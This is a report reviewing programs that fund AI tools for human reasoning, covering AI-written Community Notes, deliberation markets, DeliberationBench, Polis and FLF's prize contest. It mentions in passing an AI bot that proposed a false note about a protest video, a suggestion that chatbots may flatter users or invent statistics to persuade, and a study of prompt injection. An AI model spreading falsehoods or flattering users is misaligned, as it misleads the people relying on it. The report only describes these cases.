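The evidence on AI-written Community Notes appears to conflict. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, from the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, covers all 31,464 notes that 24 AI accounts wrote between September 2025 and March 2026. It reports that X displayed AI notes twice as often as human ones. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own bot for three months and compared its notes with human notes on the same posts. The human notes did better.

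| Study | AI notes displayed | Human notes displayed | Which human notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| R Street Institute | 18.0% | 8.9% | All of them |
| Li and Bakker | 13.1% | 18.0% | Those on posts that the bot also covered |

The likely explanation is that AI writers receive posts that users have already flagged, where a note is more welcome. Human volunteers can write about anything, including posts that hardly anyone sees. So part of the AI's lead in the first row comes from the posts it receives.

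The second row is unfair in the other direction because, on posts that received both kinds of note, two thirds of the human notes came first, and early notes collect more ratings. When Li and Bakker looked at individual ratings and adjusted for who was rating, centrists rated the AI notes about ten points higher on a hundred-point scale. When they recalculated the notes' scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher, 0.21 to 0.18.

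The bot's advantage varied by rater and topic. It was about the same among left-leaning and centrist raters, but it shrank to about one point among right-leaning raters in the version of the model that sorts raters into groups. It was large on posts about health and conspiracy theories, and close to zero on posts about AI-generated content. The bot did well where good sources had already settled the matter.

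In October 2025, a bot called Zesty Walnut Grackle, whose owner is not public, proposed a note falsely saying that a new video of a protest in Boston came from 2017. X never displayed the note, according to *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) in the *Columbia Journalism Review*, so the voting had worked as intended. But screenshots of the note spread, and Senator Ted Cruz repeated the claim.

X's own team soon did the same thing on a far larger scale. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes a company-run AI writer that produced 52% of all helpful notes in June 2026. It drafts several candidates, discards the weak ones, and deletes a published note if its early ratings are poor. The daily number of helpful notes on X has risen 86% since AI writers arrived. Among posts with a helpful note, 42% had notes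 only from AI, so AI writers were mostly covering posts that people had not covered.

Even outside that team, a few accounts do much of the work. The news site Indicator found that eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of the visible notes in the first three weeks of May, and pointed out that X had launched the program to "broaden the range of voices" in fact-checking.

Young doubted that he would have done the work without money from FLF and, separately, from the investor Jaan Tallinn. But X had opened the system to any developer, and eight AI accounts were using it by November, so without Young someone else would probably have produced the first AI note a little later. The fellowship showed that one person with a small team could build an AI note writer in weeks. This is evidence that the problem is tractable, but weaker evidence that solving it required philanthropic funding.

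### Turning reasons into a probability

Deliberation Markets, the project of Siddarth Srinivasan, a postdoctoral researcher at Harvard, collects written explanations from people and turns them into a probability. In an ordinary prediction market, people instead bet on whether something will happen, and the price serves as the crowd's probability, so the market needs an outcome to pay out on.

The explanations matter because a probability alone doesn't show what evidence it is based on. Suppose a question starts at even odds and two forecasters each say 70%. If they used separate pieces of evidence, each has moved the odds from 1:1 to 7:3, so together they move them to 49:9, or about 84%. If both relied on the same newspaper article, the combined forecast should stay at 70%. A sentence of explanation from each forecaster would show which case applies.

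People may not share their best reasons without a reward, and *Tell Me Why* (2025), which Srinivasan wrote with Ezra Karger, Michiel Bakker and Yiling Chen before the fellowship, studies how to reward them. Someone or something must then read the explanations and decide how far each should move the estimate. Language models make this easy, but if a model sets the price, a trader earns money by persuading it, and a fluent bad argument may work as well as a good one.

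An earlier result by Srinivasan, Karger and Chen is closer to the concerns of philosophers, because it removes the need for an outcome. Their market pays each forecaster according to how well the forecast predicts the forecast of somebody who comes later and knows more. If you report p and the later person reports q, you receive

q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p)

plus a fixed sum to make it worth taking part. Say you believe 70%. You don't know what the later person will learn, but you think it equally likely that they will end up at 90% or at 50%, which averages 70%. Reporting 70% gives you an expected score of −0.61. Exaggerating to 90% gives −0.76, and retreating to 50% gives −0.69. Honesty pays best, and nobody ever had to find out the truth.

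The trick works only if the later person has all your information and more, so that their opinion can stand in for the facts. It also depends on people expecting each other to be honest. The theorem shows that nobody then gains by lying, but it doesn't rule out a market where everyone expects the others to repeat the fashionable view, which would make repeating it profitable.

Srinivasan's examples of hard-to-check questions are the effects of policies that nobody can test by experiment, the moderation of online content, and events decades away. Observation could in principle answer most of these. But for a question such as whether an AI system is conscious, it isn't clear who the better-informed later person would be. A philosopher in 2040 will have read more papers than one in 2026, but their views may differ only because philosophical fashions have changed.

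Other researchers have taken up the wider idea. *Evidence Markets* (2026), on markets that reward people for disclosing evidence, cites several of Srinivasan's papers and thanks him for his comments. Those papers began before the fellowship or alongside it, so this is a sign of interest in his research generally, but little evidence of what FLF's twelve weeks added.

### Does a chatbot persuade people the way a good discussion does?

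Chatbots change people's minds about politics, and some of that influence is surely good. Someone who learns how a tax credit works and changes their view hasn't been manipulated. But it is hard to tell good influence from bad without first deciding which political opinions are correct. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) takes its standard from the deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed at Stanford. Organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing papers, have them discuss the issues in small groups and question rival experts, and then survey them again.

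The benchmark tests whether talking to a chatbot moves opinion in the same direction. The team took 65 proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023, on topics such as paying every adult $1,000 a month, solar power, voting rules, and whether chatbots should be allowed to offend people. They recruited 4,088 Americans online, assigned each to one of twelve topics and one of six leading models, and asked for their views before and after the conversation. A quarter of the participants, the control group, talked to the chatbot about travel.

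People talked for ten minutes on average, and about 44% said afterwards that the conversation had changed their views. Each person's answer shifted by about one point on average, on a scale from 0 to 10. Across the proposals, opinion tended to move the way it had in the polls. Without a real connection, a match that strong would occur by chance about one time in fifty for the questions on American politics, and one in a hundred for those on chatbots. The control group showed no such match, so the match came from discussing the topic.

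The deliberative polls had reduced polarisation, narrowing the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican by 0.31 points, while the chatbots left it about the same (+0.03). Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may tell people what they want to hear more than a fellow citizen of the other party would, though they didn't test this. The explanation is plausible, and if it is right, it limits how much any private conversation with an AI can reduce polarisation.

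They also found that the six models had very similar effects. But only about 43 people discussed each topic with each model (72 combinations in all), which is too few to detect anything but a large difference.

A good score doesn't show that a model was honest, because one that moved people the right way by making up statistics would match the polls just as well. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that different mechanisms can produce the same result, and they advise against training models to score well. They also acknowledge that a chatbot might sometimes do better than a poll, in which case the benchmark would mark it down for doing so. Polls can go out of date too, and the team left out immigration because the facts had changed too much since the last poll.

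Using the considered opinion of a random group of Americans as the measure of good influence rests on a philosophical claim. The experiment could not test that claim, so the paper defends it by argument. Of the four projects described here, only this one contains much philosophy, and people rather than AI wrote that part.

### Looking for agreement among a thousand strangers

The nonprofit Computational Democracy Project maintains Polis, an older tool in which participants write short statements and vote to agree, disagree or pass on each other's. They can't reply to statements, which keeps them from arguing. Software then groups people who vote alike and looks for statements that every group supports. For the fellowship's Polis 2.0 project, more than 1,000 Americans voted on statements about AI.

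Polis scores a statement by estimating, for each group, the chance that a member agrees, and multiplying the results. For a group of n voters, a of whom agreed, the estimate is (a + 1)/(n + 2). With two groups of 100 voters, a statement supported by 90 people in one group and 20 in the other scores 0.89 × 0.21, or about 0.18. A statement with 65 supporters in each group scores 0.65 × 0.65, or about 0.42. The second statement has only 20 more supporters in total, 130 to 110, but it scores more than twice as high because neither group is against it.

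This is the same idea as in Community Notes, and it has a similar drawback. A statement that offends nobody ("AI should benefit everyone") does very well, but legislators can't act on it. An ordinary survey of a thousand people has a margin of error of about three points, but nobody votes on every statement in a long list, and a statement that only 200 people saw has a margin of about seven. The result can also include only statements that participants wrote or organisers suggested.

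The cohort's other projects spread across FLF's two themes of coordination and epistemics, and ranged from forecasting to scenario planning.

### What was left a year later

In 2026, a reader of Forethought's newsletter, which had published sketches of similar tools, asked about the fellowship's future. Someone on FLF's side replied that more fellowships were under consideration but "currently uncertain", and that several of the 2025 projects were continuing, in several cases with FLF's support. The respondent didn't name these projects but, when asked for a concrete project on scenario planning, pointed to a tool called Deep Future.

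It is encouraging that several projects continued, but "several" is vague. If it means five, a fifth of the projects were still going, some of them with FLF's funding. FLF could easily publish a short entry for each of the 25 projects, stating whether the tool has users and who funds it. This would be more useful to the next funder than an essay on why the area matters.

The DeliberationBench paper appeared in March 2026 with its code and data. Its authors also had other backers, including the Institute for Humane Studies. Young said he would probably raise money to start an organisation that would write notes and try to bring the Community Notes algorithm to other platforms. Miller and colleagues cite him among the independent developers who have used X's system. They report that 19 of the 65 accounts that began the approval process were still active, but don't say whether his was one of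 them.

An incubator expects most of its projects to fail and one or two to grow, so a low survival rate wouldn't by itself be a bad sign. It's too early to say whether any will grow. FLF's next step was a prize contest in 2026. Its researcher Oliver Sourbut mentors in MATS, a program that pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced researchers. He offers a few hours a week to people who want to work on collective intelligence, foresight, or laws and institutions for a world full of AI agents. For collective intelligence, he usually wants someone who can build software or manage its development. He says he has the fewest concrete ideas about laws and institutions.

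The same reader of Forethought's newsletter raised what may be the biggest obstacle to all of these tools: even if the AI behind them were fair, half the public might think it leans left and the other half that it leans right. The reply acknowledged that distrust may hold some applications back, but expressed hope that tests of a model's honesty and fairness would help. Every AI-written Community Note on X carries a label, and right-leaning raters gave those notes much less of a rating advantage than other raters did. They may distrust the label, or the notes may be slanted. Nobody has yet tested this by showing people the same notes with and without the label.

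### Is any of this wisdom or philosophy?

FLF sought wisdom in the essay competition's sense of avoiding large-scale errors, but it wanted people and institutions to be the wise ones, with AI helping. Sourbut defines "reasoning" as the whole cycle of observing, understanding, learning, deciding and acting, for anyone from a single person to humanity. That covers nearly everything people do with their minds, but neither his list nor FLF's announcement mentions philosophy.

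There is still a good case for starting with these tools. They give quick feedback. Young could see within days whether raters liked his notes, while Elliott Thornley waited years for a serious reply to his theorems about shutdown. People will also have to decide how far to trust AI philosophers, and a public that can't agree on when a video was filmed isn't ready to judge an AI's argument about consciousness. And many of the disasters that worry FLF wouldn't come from bad philosophy. Governments that misread each other's plans, for example, need better information and a way to make promises.

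The opposing case is that these methods rely on sources that can settle a question, which philosophy lacks. Young's bot may only say what its linked source says. For the date of a protest, that source is a news agency. For whether an AI system can suffer, it would be a philosopher, and another philosopher who had read all the same facts would disagree. Bridging algorithms have a different problem, because they reward what opposing camps already accept. A Polis survey of British landowners and merchants in 1750 would have found broad agreement across the groups on many things we now think monstrous, and the few people who objected to slavery would have shown up as noise.

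Deliberation is supposed to change opinions as well as measure them, and the deliberative polls did change some. This is the most promising link between the two kinds of work. But those polls asked about taxes, energy, voting and how chatbots should behave, where people often change their minds when they learn a fact. FLF's fellows could have tried their tools on a question on which people disagree even when they agree on the facts, such as what we owe to future generations, and asked philosophers to judge blind whether the participants' arguments had improved. With a working chat interface and a pool of paid volunteers, that would have taken one fellow perhaps a month.

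## Prizes and small grants for working tools

In 2026 FLF set aside about $200,000 for its Epistemic Case Study Competition, in which people showed how to use AI to build knowledge bases that strangers can trust and extend. FLF had paid its 2025 fellows stipends, but competition entrants won prizes only if the judges liked their work. Two other programs offered smaller amounts for tools. A 2025 hackathon had $10,000 in prizes, and the Cosmos Institute gives builders up to $10,000 before they start.

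Sourbut and Jacobson, who announced FLF's competition, think first-rate investigations of hard questions are rare mainly because they take so long. In their view, insight helps, but the limiting factor is usually diligence, which AI can supply in plenty. The ten admired investigations that FLF attached to its *Judging Criteria* (2026) only partly support this. Some do seem to have depended on patience, such as Elisabeth Bik's work exposing faulty images in scientific papers. But Nadel and Pritchett are on the list for pointing out that "the same" aid program often differs from place to place, and reading more papers doesn't guarantee that anyone will notice that. None of the ten comes from philosophy, where a lack of diligence seems a less likely reason for slow progress.

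### Why a virus, a collider and eggs

Sourbut and Jacobson chose three questions that are hard for different reasons. They warned entrants that the judges would try other difficult cases, so that nobody would tune a tool to these three.

The dispute over the origin of COVID-19 is unusually well documented. In early 2024 Saar Wilf, founder of Rootclaim, a project that estimates the probability of contested claims, debated Peter Miller for $100,000. Wilf argued that the virus escaped from a laboratory, and Miller that it passed to people from animals. After about 15 hours of argument, both judges, a microbiologist and an applied mathematician, decided firmly for Miller. The core material for entrants was an account of the debate on the blog Astral Codex Ten, according to which the judges were paid $5,000 each for about 100 hours of work.

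Even so, an outsider would struggle to learn much from that record. Rootclaim complained that the format favoured whichever debater had memorised more. Six analyses of the same evidence, all using Bayes' theorem, gave answers that spanned 23 orders of magnitude. The method can easily produce gaps this large, because the analyst starts with the odds of one explanation against the other and multiplies them by a factor for each piece of evidence. If two analysts disagree by a factor of ten, in the same direction, about each of 23 pieces, they end up 10²³ apart, even though neither made an extreme judgement at any step. Their final probabilities would hardly help a reader, who needs to know which steps they disagree about and why.

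The second question is whether the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN near Geneva, could create a black hole that destroys the Earth. Physicists consider this settled, but their confidence rests on a large body of physics that few outsiders can follow. A good tool would show which assumptions the safety argument depends on and which are the most speculative. However, software built to find weak points will always find some, and readers may take a list of them as a reason to worry.

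The question about eggs is included because it is vague. Whether eggs are good for you may depend on who you are and how many you eat, and much of the work is deciding what to ask and what would count as an answer. Sourbut and Jacobson think many everyday questions are like this. Of the three cases, this one takes the most philosophical skill, though the relevant evidence is still medical.

### From messy sources to a judgement

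FLF divides an investigation into three layers. Ingestion turns sources into separate claims, each with a record of who made it, when and in what context. Structure records how the claims bear on one another. Assessment is deciding what to believe or what to look up next.

Suppose 40 web pages state that eggs are harmless. In the ingestion layer, software recognises the same claim in 40 wordings and records the source of each. In the structure layer, it finds that 38 of the pages rely on one study, which covered only healthy adults, so its finding is narrower than the pages' claim. In the assessment layer, it reports that the 40 pages amount to at most three pieces of evidence, and that the main one leaves out people with diabetes. The same procedure would stop an egg producer from making a claim look popular by publishing 30 pages.

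FLF's list for the assessment layer is the most ambitious. It includes finding the cruxes, which are the disagreements that would most change the overall picture if resolved. It also includes noticing when a debater's phrasing persuades more than the evidence does, and working out how confident to be when the whole model might be wrong.

Keeping the layers separate lets people who disagree share most of the work. Someone who favors the laboratory leak theory and someone who favors the animal market theory could use one map of the claims and argue only about how much weight each claim deserves. Sourbut and Jacobson say existing tools don't allow this. AI research assistants and personal wikis mostly produce documents for one investigator, which other people can't easily combine or check.

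The separation is imperfect. If the software merges "investigators first found the virus at the market" with "the virus first spread at the market", it favors one side before anyone has assessed anything. FLF was aware of the problem and invited, among other things, a shared format that links different people's work while preserving such distinctions.

Much of this would carry over to philosophy. Philosophical claims have authors and dates, and philosophers support and attack each other's claims in ways that software can record. Richard Yetter Chappell's winning essay in the 2024 competition proposed a map of this kind. Software might also find the premise that two philosophers' disagreement depends on. Judging how confident to be is harder to carry over, because forecasters learn it by seeing how their past forecasts turned out, and philosophers rarely learn whether they were right.

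### Beating the tool that everyone has

FLF gave its judges seven criteria and told them that an entry could win the top prize by doing very well on a few.

| Criterion | What earns a good mark |
|---|---|
| Epistemic uplift | A thoughtful person reasons better about the case, and can see which evidence drives the conclusion |
| Generalisability | The method works on cases of different shapes, including new ones |
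| Compounding and shareability | Another team can pick up the output and extend it |
| Scalability | Results improve with better models, more computing or more contributors |
| Methodological transparency | The judges can tell why the method has its shape and where its maker is unsure |
| Adversarial robustness | The output survives misleading sources and readers with an axe to grind |
| Insight | The entry changes how the judges think about the problem |

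This contest is more informative than the 2024 essay competition because its first criterion required judges to compare entries with what existing AI tools could do. Before scoring an entry, judges were to check what an off-the-shelf deep-research tool, or a careful session with Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, produced on the same question. The entry had to be "meaningfully better than that".

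Work on wisdom has to meet a standard close to this one if it is to do more than make AI more capable. Everyone had access to the same general models, so whatever an entry added to the baseline came from the method. But the baseline keeps rising, so a workflow that beat Claude Code in July might not beat the version available at Christmas. A trick that makes up for a weakness in today's models loses its value when that weakness is fixed. FLF tried to allow for this with the scalability criterion, which favours methods that gain from better models, but nobody can check whether a method does so until those models arrive.

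The comparison was also informal. A judge who has read an entrant's explanation of a clever method knows which output is which. "Epistemic uplift" means an effect on readers, but the judges reported their own impressions. The collider case would have suited a proper test because its answer isn't in dispute. FLF could have given some readers the baseline report and others the entry, and asked both groups how safe the collider is and why.

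*Judging Criteria* is sensible in other respects. The judges were to run each tool on a question that interested them, and to prefer a rough prototype with a clear method to a polished product whose workings were hidden. They promised about ten pages' worth of attention per entry, however large the knowledge base. Entrants chose which parts the judges should see first and would naturally choose the good ones, but the judges could look elsewhere.

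### What the prizes bought

FLF announced the contest on 4 June 2026 and closed it on 19 July. Anyone could send in a plan by 21 June and hear whether it looked on track for a prize. In an update of 1 October, FLF reported more than $200,000 in awards and said it was still investing in the area.

Prizes came in three tiers: Promising ($5,000 to $15,000), Strong ($15,000 to $35,000) and Transformative ($35,000 to $50,000). With a ceiling of $50,000, a total above $200,000 means at least five prizes. FLF had said it would rather give a few large awards than many small ones, that it might not award $50,000 at all, and that it would enlarge the pool if it received a lot of strong work. Spending the full amount is therefore some evidence that the judges found work they thought better than the baseline, but only some, because the organisers wanted the area to succeed and had already set the money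 aside.

Bruce Lewis's entry shows what a prize at the very bottom of that scale paid for. The instructions that Lewis wrote for HowTruthful, his site for rating statements, take an AI agent and its user through these steps:

1. The user gives the agent a document or a YouTube video.
2. The agent cuts it into single statements. For a video, it links each statement to the moment when the speaker made it.
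3. It turns questions into definite claims and rewrites each statement so that it makes sense alone. "It looks blue" becomes "The sky looks blue".
4. It connects the statements as arguments for or against one another.
5. The user corrects the result, imports it into HowTruthful, and rates each statement from one to five.

Lewis refined the instructions as he worked through the cases. An early version gave him an imperfect map of the egg question, and he repaired one branch by hand. After another week of work, he mapped the collider argument. He spent the most time on COVID-19, which led to most of the refinements, and split the material so that a user can import the two judges' decisions first and build on them.

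Lewis, who wants people to decide for themselves what is true, used FLF's layers to divide the work between AI and people. AI does the ingestion and structure, which are tedious, and people do all of the assessment.

That line fits poorly with the scalability criterion, under which a method shouldn't depend on any single step that people do by hand, because rating every statement is such a step. If a map of the COVID-19 debate had 500 statements and each took thirty seconds to rate, a reader would need more than four hours, and few people would finish. The judges' published comment instead asked for "a bit more meat on the backend", meaning the part of the system that lets many people work together, because in the version Lewis entered, each user's opinions stayed on that user's own device. Since the contest, Lewis has let subscribers, who pay $10 a year, publish a whole tree of arguments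 with one click. Someone who rates another person's published statements now gets a linked copy of the argument that they can edit.

The judges said they were divided over interfaces in general, not only over his. That may be a bad sign for a contest meant to find what helps people reason. Some judges found the same bare page charming and others didn't, and they could have learned whether it helps ordinary readers only from those readers.

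The best entrants may have stood to gain more from later funding than from the prize money. FLF expected to pay some people to continue their work, on terms to be agreed case by case, and estimated a 75% chance that a $50,000 winner would get such an offer. It also wants to use the tools, and says that good ones could influence how it spends millions of dollars a year. If FLF changes a grant because of a winning tool, that would be better evidence of the tool's value than any judge's score, since FLF would be risking its own money on the tool's output.

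The COVID-19 debate gives a rough benchmark for whether the tools are worth the money. Its two judges cost $10,000 together, so $200,000 would have paid for pairs of judges to spend the same time on twenty more questions. A reusable method has to do comparable work on more than twenty questions before it costs less than judges, and on more still if it is expensive to run. That is a modest requirement for software, if the work really is comparable.

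### Nine demos and a question

The 2025 hackathon cost a twentieth as much. Manifund, which runs a website for funding projects, held it with Elicit, the company run by Andreas Stuhlmüller, who judged the 2024 essays. About forty people came, the judges saw nine projects, and three winners shared $10,000.

In his opening speech, Stuhlmüller argued that AI for epistemics had recently become tractable. Models were now good and cheap enough to check every sentence of a document or go through all news articles. Building tools had also become easier. He told participants they could paste a project description into Cursor, an AI programming tool, type "please continue" five times and have a working demo.

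If that's true, a working demo is no longer much of an achievement. Stuhlmüller himself asked what evidence would show that a tool improves anyone's thinking, rather than being a fun interface with knobs to play with. Most of the nine projects had no such evidence yet. One browser extension turned news stories into forecasting questions, but Austin Chen of Manifund, who wrote most of the published comments, couldn't tell if the questions were any good. Another program scored every project on Manifund's site for possible funding. Stuhlmüller said he needed it, but Chen doubted the scores. A third laid out decisions in a table that Chen loved, though the tool's builder seemed unimpressed by what the model put in the table.

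Campbell Hutcheson's Symphronesis was one of the three winners, according to Manifund. It reads the comments under a LessWrong post, finds the passages that commenters dispute, and highlights them in colour so that readers can jump from a sentence to the objection. This modest tool covers one part of FLF's structure layer. Someone at the event thought it was a pity to build it for LessWrong, which already had better features of this kind than any other site.

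A team that included Panda Smith, who works at Elicit, came closest to testing its tool. The team used language models to look for errors in published research serious enough to justify a retraction, using only the reasoning in each paper. Smith was surprised by how many they found. Chen praised the team for running the tool on a hundred papers, where others showed one or two successes.

A tool that flags many papers may have found many bad ones or raised many false alarms. Suppose 20 papers in a thousand contain the kind of error the tool looks for, and it catches 16 of them but also wrongly flags 5% of the sound papers. Of its 65 warnings, 49 are mistaken. A person still has to read the flagged papers to tell which are which, although reading 65 papers is much quicker than reading a thousand.

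Another entry was a version of Polis, the agreement-finding software, in which language models suggested statements and voted alongside people. Chen thought it the most ambitious of the nine, but it had no working demo. It was also flawed in principle, because Polis is useful for showing officials what real people accept, and the models' votes are only predictions of that.

The hackathon's clearest lasting result is a group of people. Chen had persuaded a reluctant Stuhlmüller to hold a hackathon first and leave ideas such as a grants program or a fellowship for later. FLF opened its fellowship in July of that year. Three of the six people whom Sourbut and Jacobson thank for help with the 2026 contest, including Stuhlmüller and Chen, had been at the hackathon. Introducing people who went on to shape a $200,000 contest seems a good return on $10,000 in prizes, though many of them already knew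 each other. Chen wrote that it would be hard to think of more central people for the field, which also means that the event mostly didn't bring in new people.

### Up to $10,000 and ninety days

The Cosmos Institute is an American nonprofit that describes itself as an academy for "philosopher-builders", people who combine philosophical reflection with engineering. In May 2025, it and the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech nonprofit, launched a $1 million program for AI that helps people seek the truth. Part of the $1 million was computing time from the company Prime Intellect. The program offered grants of $1,000 to $10,000, with more for exceptional ideas, and decisions in about three weeks (FIRE, 2025). Recipients then had ninety days to produce a working prototype.

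FIRE's examples of what it might fund include an AI that challenges the user's assumptions, an arena where AI models debate while a crowd scores them live, and a tamper-proof public log of every answer a system gives. Some of these have more to do with truth than others. The log would prove what an AI system had said, which is useful when someone accuses a company of quietly changing its answers, but it wouldn't show that any answer was right. The crowd's score measures persuasiveness, which FLF wanted its tools to separate from evidence.

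The first of these ideas can be very cheap to try. One participant at the hackathon wrote instructions that made GPT-4.5 push back in a way that was worth arguing with. It wasn't perfect, but the participant liked arguing with it much more than with other language models.

By late 2026 the program had three tracks, according to the Cosmos Institute's *Cosmos Grants* page. The track with FIRE and the one on human autonomy closed their latest round on 26 July. The third, with the Institute for Humane Studies, usually gives scholars in the humanities, social sciences, philosophy, policy and law less than $5,000 to use AI tools in their own research. It is the closest of the three to automating philosophy, because it funds working philosophers' use of AI. If recipients recorded which parts of their work the tools did well, Cosmos would have the kind of evidence that entrants in the 2024 essay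 competition were asked for but mostly didn't provide.

Cosmos highlights six past projects.

| Project | What the grantee made | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Priori | A tool that shows the hidden choices in an AI's answer as controls beside it | A joint study of its effects on autonomy, and a Cosmos fellowship for the builder |
| MoSaIC | A way of assessing how people learn together, using AI analysis and expert judgement | Conference papers, as part of a PhD at the MIT Media Lab |
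| Thought Refractor | A tool that turns text into flowcharts, timelines and concept maps | A startup called Wondering |
| TLM-1 | A language model that learns when a document was written as well as what is in it | A paper at ACL 2026, a conference on language processing |
| Prompt Injection as Role Confusion | A study of why language models obey instructions planted by outsiders | A paper at ICML, a machine-learning conference, and a win in an OpenAI security contest |
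| Campus | A tool that adapts complex projects to a learner's skill | A written account of the lessons, then a different company |

These are good results for grants of this size, but Cosmos chose them as highlights, so they don't show how often a grant leads to anything. The grants also contributed more to some results than to others. A PhD student at MIT has a supervisor, a salary and several years, and $10,000 is a small part of what the work cost. The list has also moved somewhat away from the original subject, since the study of planted instructions is useful security research but only loosely connected to helping people find the truth.

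TLM-1, a model trained on American English written between 1990 and 2019, can detect when a word changes meaning, as "cell" did when it moved from biology towards telephones. Philosophers often argue about whether people in different decades meant the same thing by a word like "privacy" or "intelligence". A model like this could give them evidence about how usage changed, though its builder may not have had this use in mind. Philosophers would still have to work out what follows from that evidence.

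Priori fits the program's aims best. Every AI answer contains unrequested decisions about tone, emphasis and values. If you ask whether to accept a job in another city, for example, the answer may rest on an unstated assumption that salary matters more than living near your parents. Priori would show that assumption next to the answer as a control you could change.

Any answer depends on a huge number of choices, and somebody has to pick the few worth showing. If a model picks them, the user is deferring to it about what to question, and may feel more in control without being so. The displayed choices might also not be the ones that produced the answer. The builder plans research on making such tools faithful, and the study with another grantee should show whether users exercise more judgement or just move sliders.

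### Whether people should do their own thinking

The Cosmos Institute prefers tools like Priori because it wants AI to strengthen people's autonomy, by which it means their capacity to decide what to do and how to live. People once handed memory over to writing and copying over to the printing press, but Cosmos thinks AI tempts them, for the first time, to hand over these decisions. FIRE likewise wants AI to sharpen human inquiry, not replace it.

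This is a different aim from getting AI to do philosophy. Suppose an AI system correctly worked out whether AI systems are conscious. The people behind the contests for automated philosophy would count that as a triumph. Cosmos would also want to know whether people understood the reasoning and could contest it. If they had just accepted the correct answer, Cosmos would think they had lost something.

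David Manley, the essay judge, also wanted people to be able to follow an AI philosopher's reasoning, but so that they would have grounds to trust the AI. If the AI had a long record of being right, people would have less need to follow its reasoning in order to trust it. That record would not address the worry about autonomy, and might make the problem worse, because people hand over more decisions to an adviser who is usually right.

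The case for autonomy is strongest for decisions about one's own life. If I choose the wrong career after careful thought, the mistake is mine, and there's some value in having made it myself. The case is weaker when the mistake harms others. If a government uses its own careful judgement and decides that a suffering AI system feels nothing, it has protected its autonomy, but the system suffers for the mistake. A defender of Cosmos could reply that officials who can't follow an AI's argument also can't notice when it is wrong. That's true of current systems, but it is Manley's argument again, which appeals to reliability rather than the value of deciding for oneself.

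FLF falls somewhere in between. It wants people to reason better, but it also wants workflows that can run with little or no human involvement, so that good investigations become common. Cosmos funds work on reducing "excessive deference to AI systems". FLF would count a workflow that investigates a thousand questions unattended as a success, while Cosmos would presumably want to know what people reading the results still do for themselves. Still, Lewis won money from FLF for a tool that Cosmos could also have funded.

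Cosmos and FIRE describe their method as translating philosophy into code. The philosophy is mostly settled in advance. FIRE mentions Socratic questioning and "Mill's Trident", John Stuart Mill's argument that silencing an opinion does harm whether the opinion is true, partly true or false. The grants pay people to build on these ideas, not to find out whether they're correct. That's a reasonable way to get tools made, but even a very successful round wouldn't show that philosophy itself is tractable.

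### Who pays when a tool fails

A prize funder pays only for results, while a grant funder pays for attempts. Suppose ten builders each have an idea that takes $10,000 worth of work, and three of the ideas will turn out well, but nobody knows which. A funder that pays all ten in advance spends $100,000, while one that offers $20,000 for each good tool gets the same three tools for $60,000. The builders bear the $40,000 difference, since together they have done $100,000 worth of work, and seven of them are paid nothing.

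The saving also depends on all ten entering. Each has a three in ten chance of winning $20,000, which averages $6,000 for $10,000 worth of work, so anyone who does the calculation won't enter. To make entering worthwhile, the funder would have to raise each prize to about $33,300, and three prizes would then cost the same as ten grants.

Prizes are cheap only when entrants get something else out of taking part. Some enjoy it, want the reputation or hope for a job offer. Others, like Lewis, have already done most of the work for their own reasons. The prize money looks much less attractive to somebody starting from nothing. One reader of FLF's announcement on LessWrong had experience of using language models for careful literature research and was thinking of taking a short sabbatical to work on tools like these, but said that 19 July was too soon.

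Cosmos pays its grants in advance, but most are too small to support someone without other income. A $10,000 grant over ninety days comes to about $3,300 a month before tax, and many grants are smaller. That won't replace a salary in most American cities. The FLF fellowship paid at least $25,000 for twelve weeks, which is enough for many people to leave a job for a summer. Small grants therefore tend to reach the same people as prizes, those with a PhD place, a company or savings. They give these people a deadline, some computing time and a reason to put this project ahead of their others.

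The two funding methods also lead people to build different things. FLF's entrants all worked on the same three questions under published criteria, so judges could compare their methods with each other and with the baseline. Cosmos let applicants propose their own projects, and got a learning tool, a language model that understands dates and a security paper, which nobody could sensibly rank against each other. That freedom helps when the funder doesn't yet know what would be useful, but it makes it harder to learn afterwards whether the money advanced the area.

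Grant funders have to predict which applicants will do good work. Cosmos limits the loss from a wrong prediction by keeping grants small, usually $10,000 or less. A prize funder doesn't have to make that prediction, but it does have to define good work in advance. FLF's criteria took a page and a half, and the last one covers insights FLF hadn't thought of.

Both funders have ended up with a mixture. FLF gave entrants early feedback on their plans, which lets someone with a weak idea stop after two weeks, and it promised further money to the strongest. Cosmos gave Priori's builder a small grant first and a fellowship later. In both cases the first payment works partly as a trial. The funder sees someone work for a few weeks or months before committing more, so a bad choice costs it much less than hiring someone based on an application would. But a trial of ninety days or less selects people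 who can build a prototype quickly, which AI programming tools have made the easy part. Neither trial tests whether someone has the patience to keep a knowledge base accurate for five years or to find out whether its readers reason any better.

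## Research groups: Forethought and its work on AI and philosophy

A standing research group lets salaried researchers spend a year on a question that a ninety-day grant would barely give them time to define. They can drop a line of work that goes badly, return to it when AI models improve, and take a month to answer a critic. Prizes and short fellowships mostly don't allow this. The drawback is that donors can't easily tell what their money bought. The organisers of a prize can count the entries and read the winning ones, but a donor to a group that works on a dozen subjects has to trust the staff to pick the right ones.

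Forethought, which paid for the 2026 contest for essays written mostly by AI, is the main research group working on AI and philosophy. It works on macrostrategy, the study of the largest questions about how humanity's future could go, and especially on how people should handle the arrival of AI far more capable than themselves. AI that does philosophy is a small part of its work.

### Who pays for it and who works there

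Max Dalton, William MacAskill, Tom Davidson and Amrit Sidhu-Brar founded Forethought, which began work in mid-2024, according to its launch announcement, *Forethought*. MacAskill was previously an associate professor of moral philosophy at Oxford. Two wealthy donors gave enough money to fund the group until about March 2026.

Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) gives a 2026 budget of $4.1 million for about 13 full-time staff, or $5.1 million for 16 if donations allowed. That is roughly $317,000 a person, including overheads and events. The lower budget is more than the combined total of the CAIS grant, FLF's 2025 stipends at their highest estimate, and the prize money in FLF's contest and both essay contests, which is about $3.2 million. By August 2026 Forethought had 15 staff, so it had probably raised some of the extra money.

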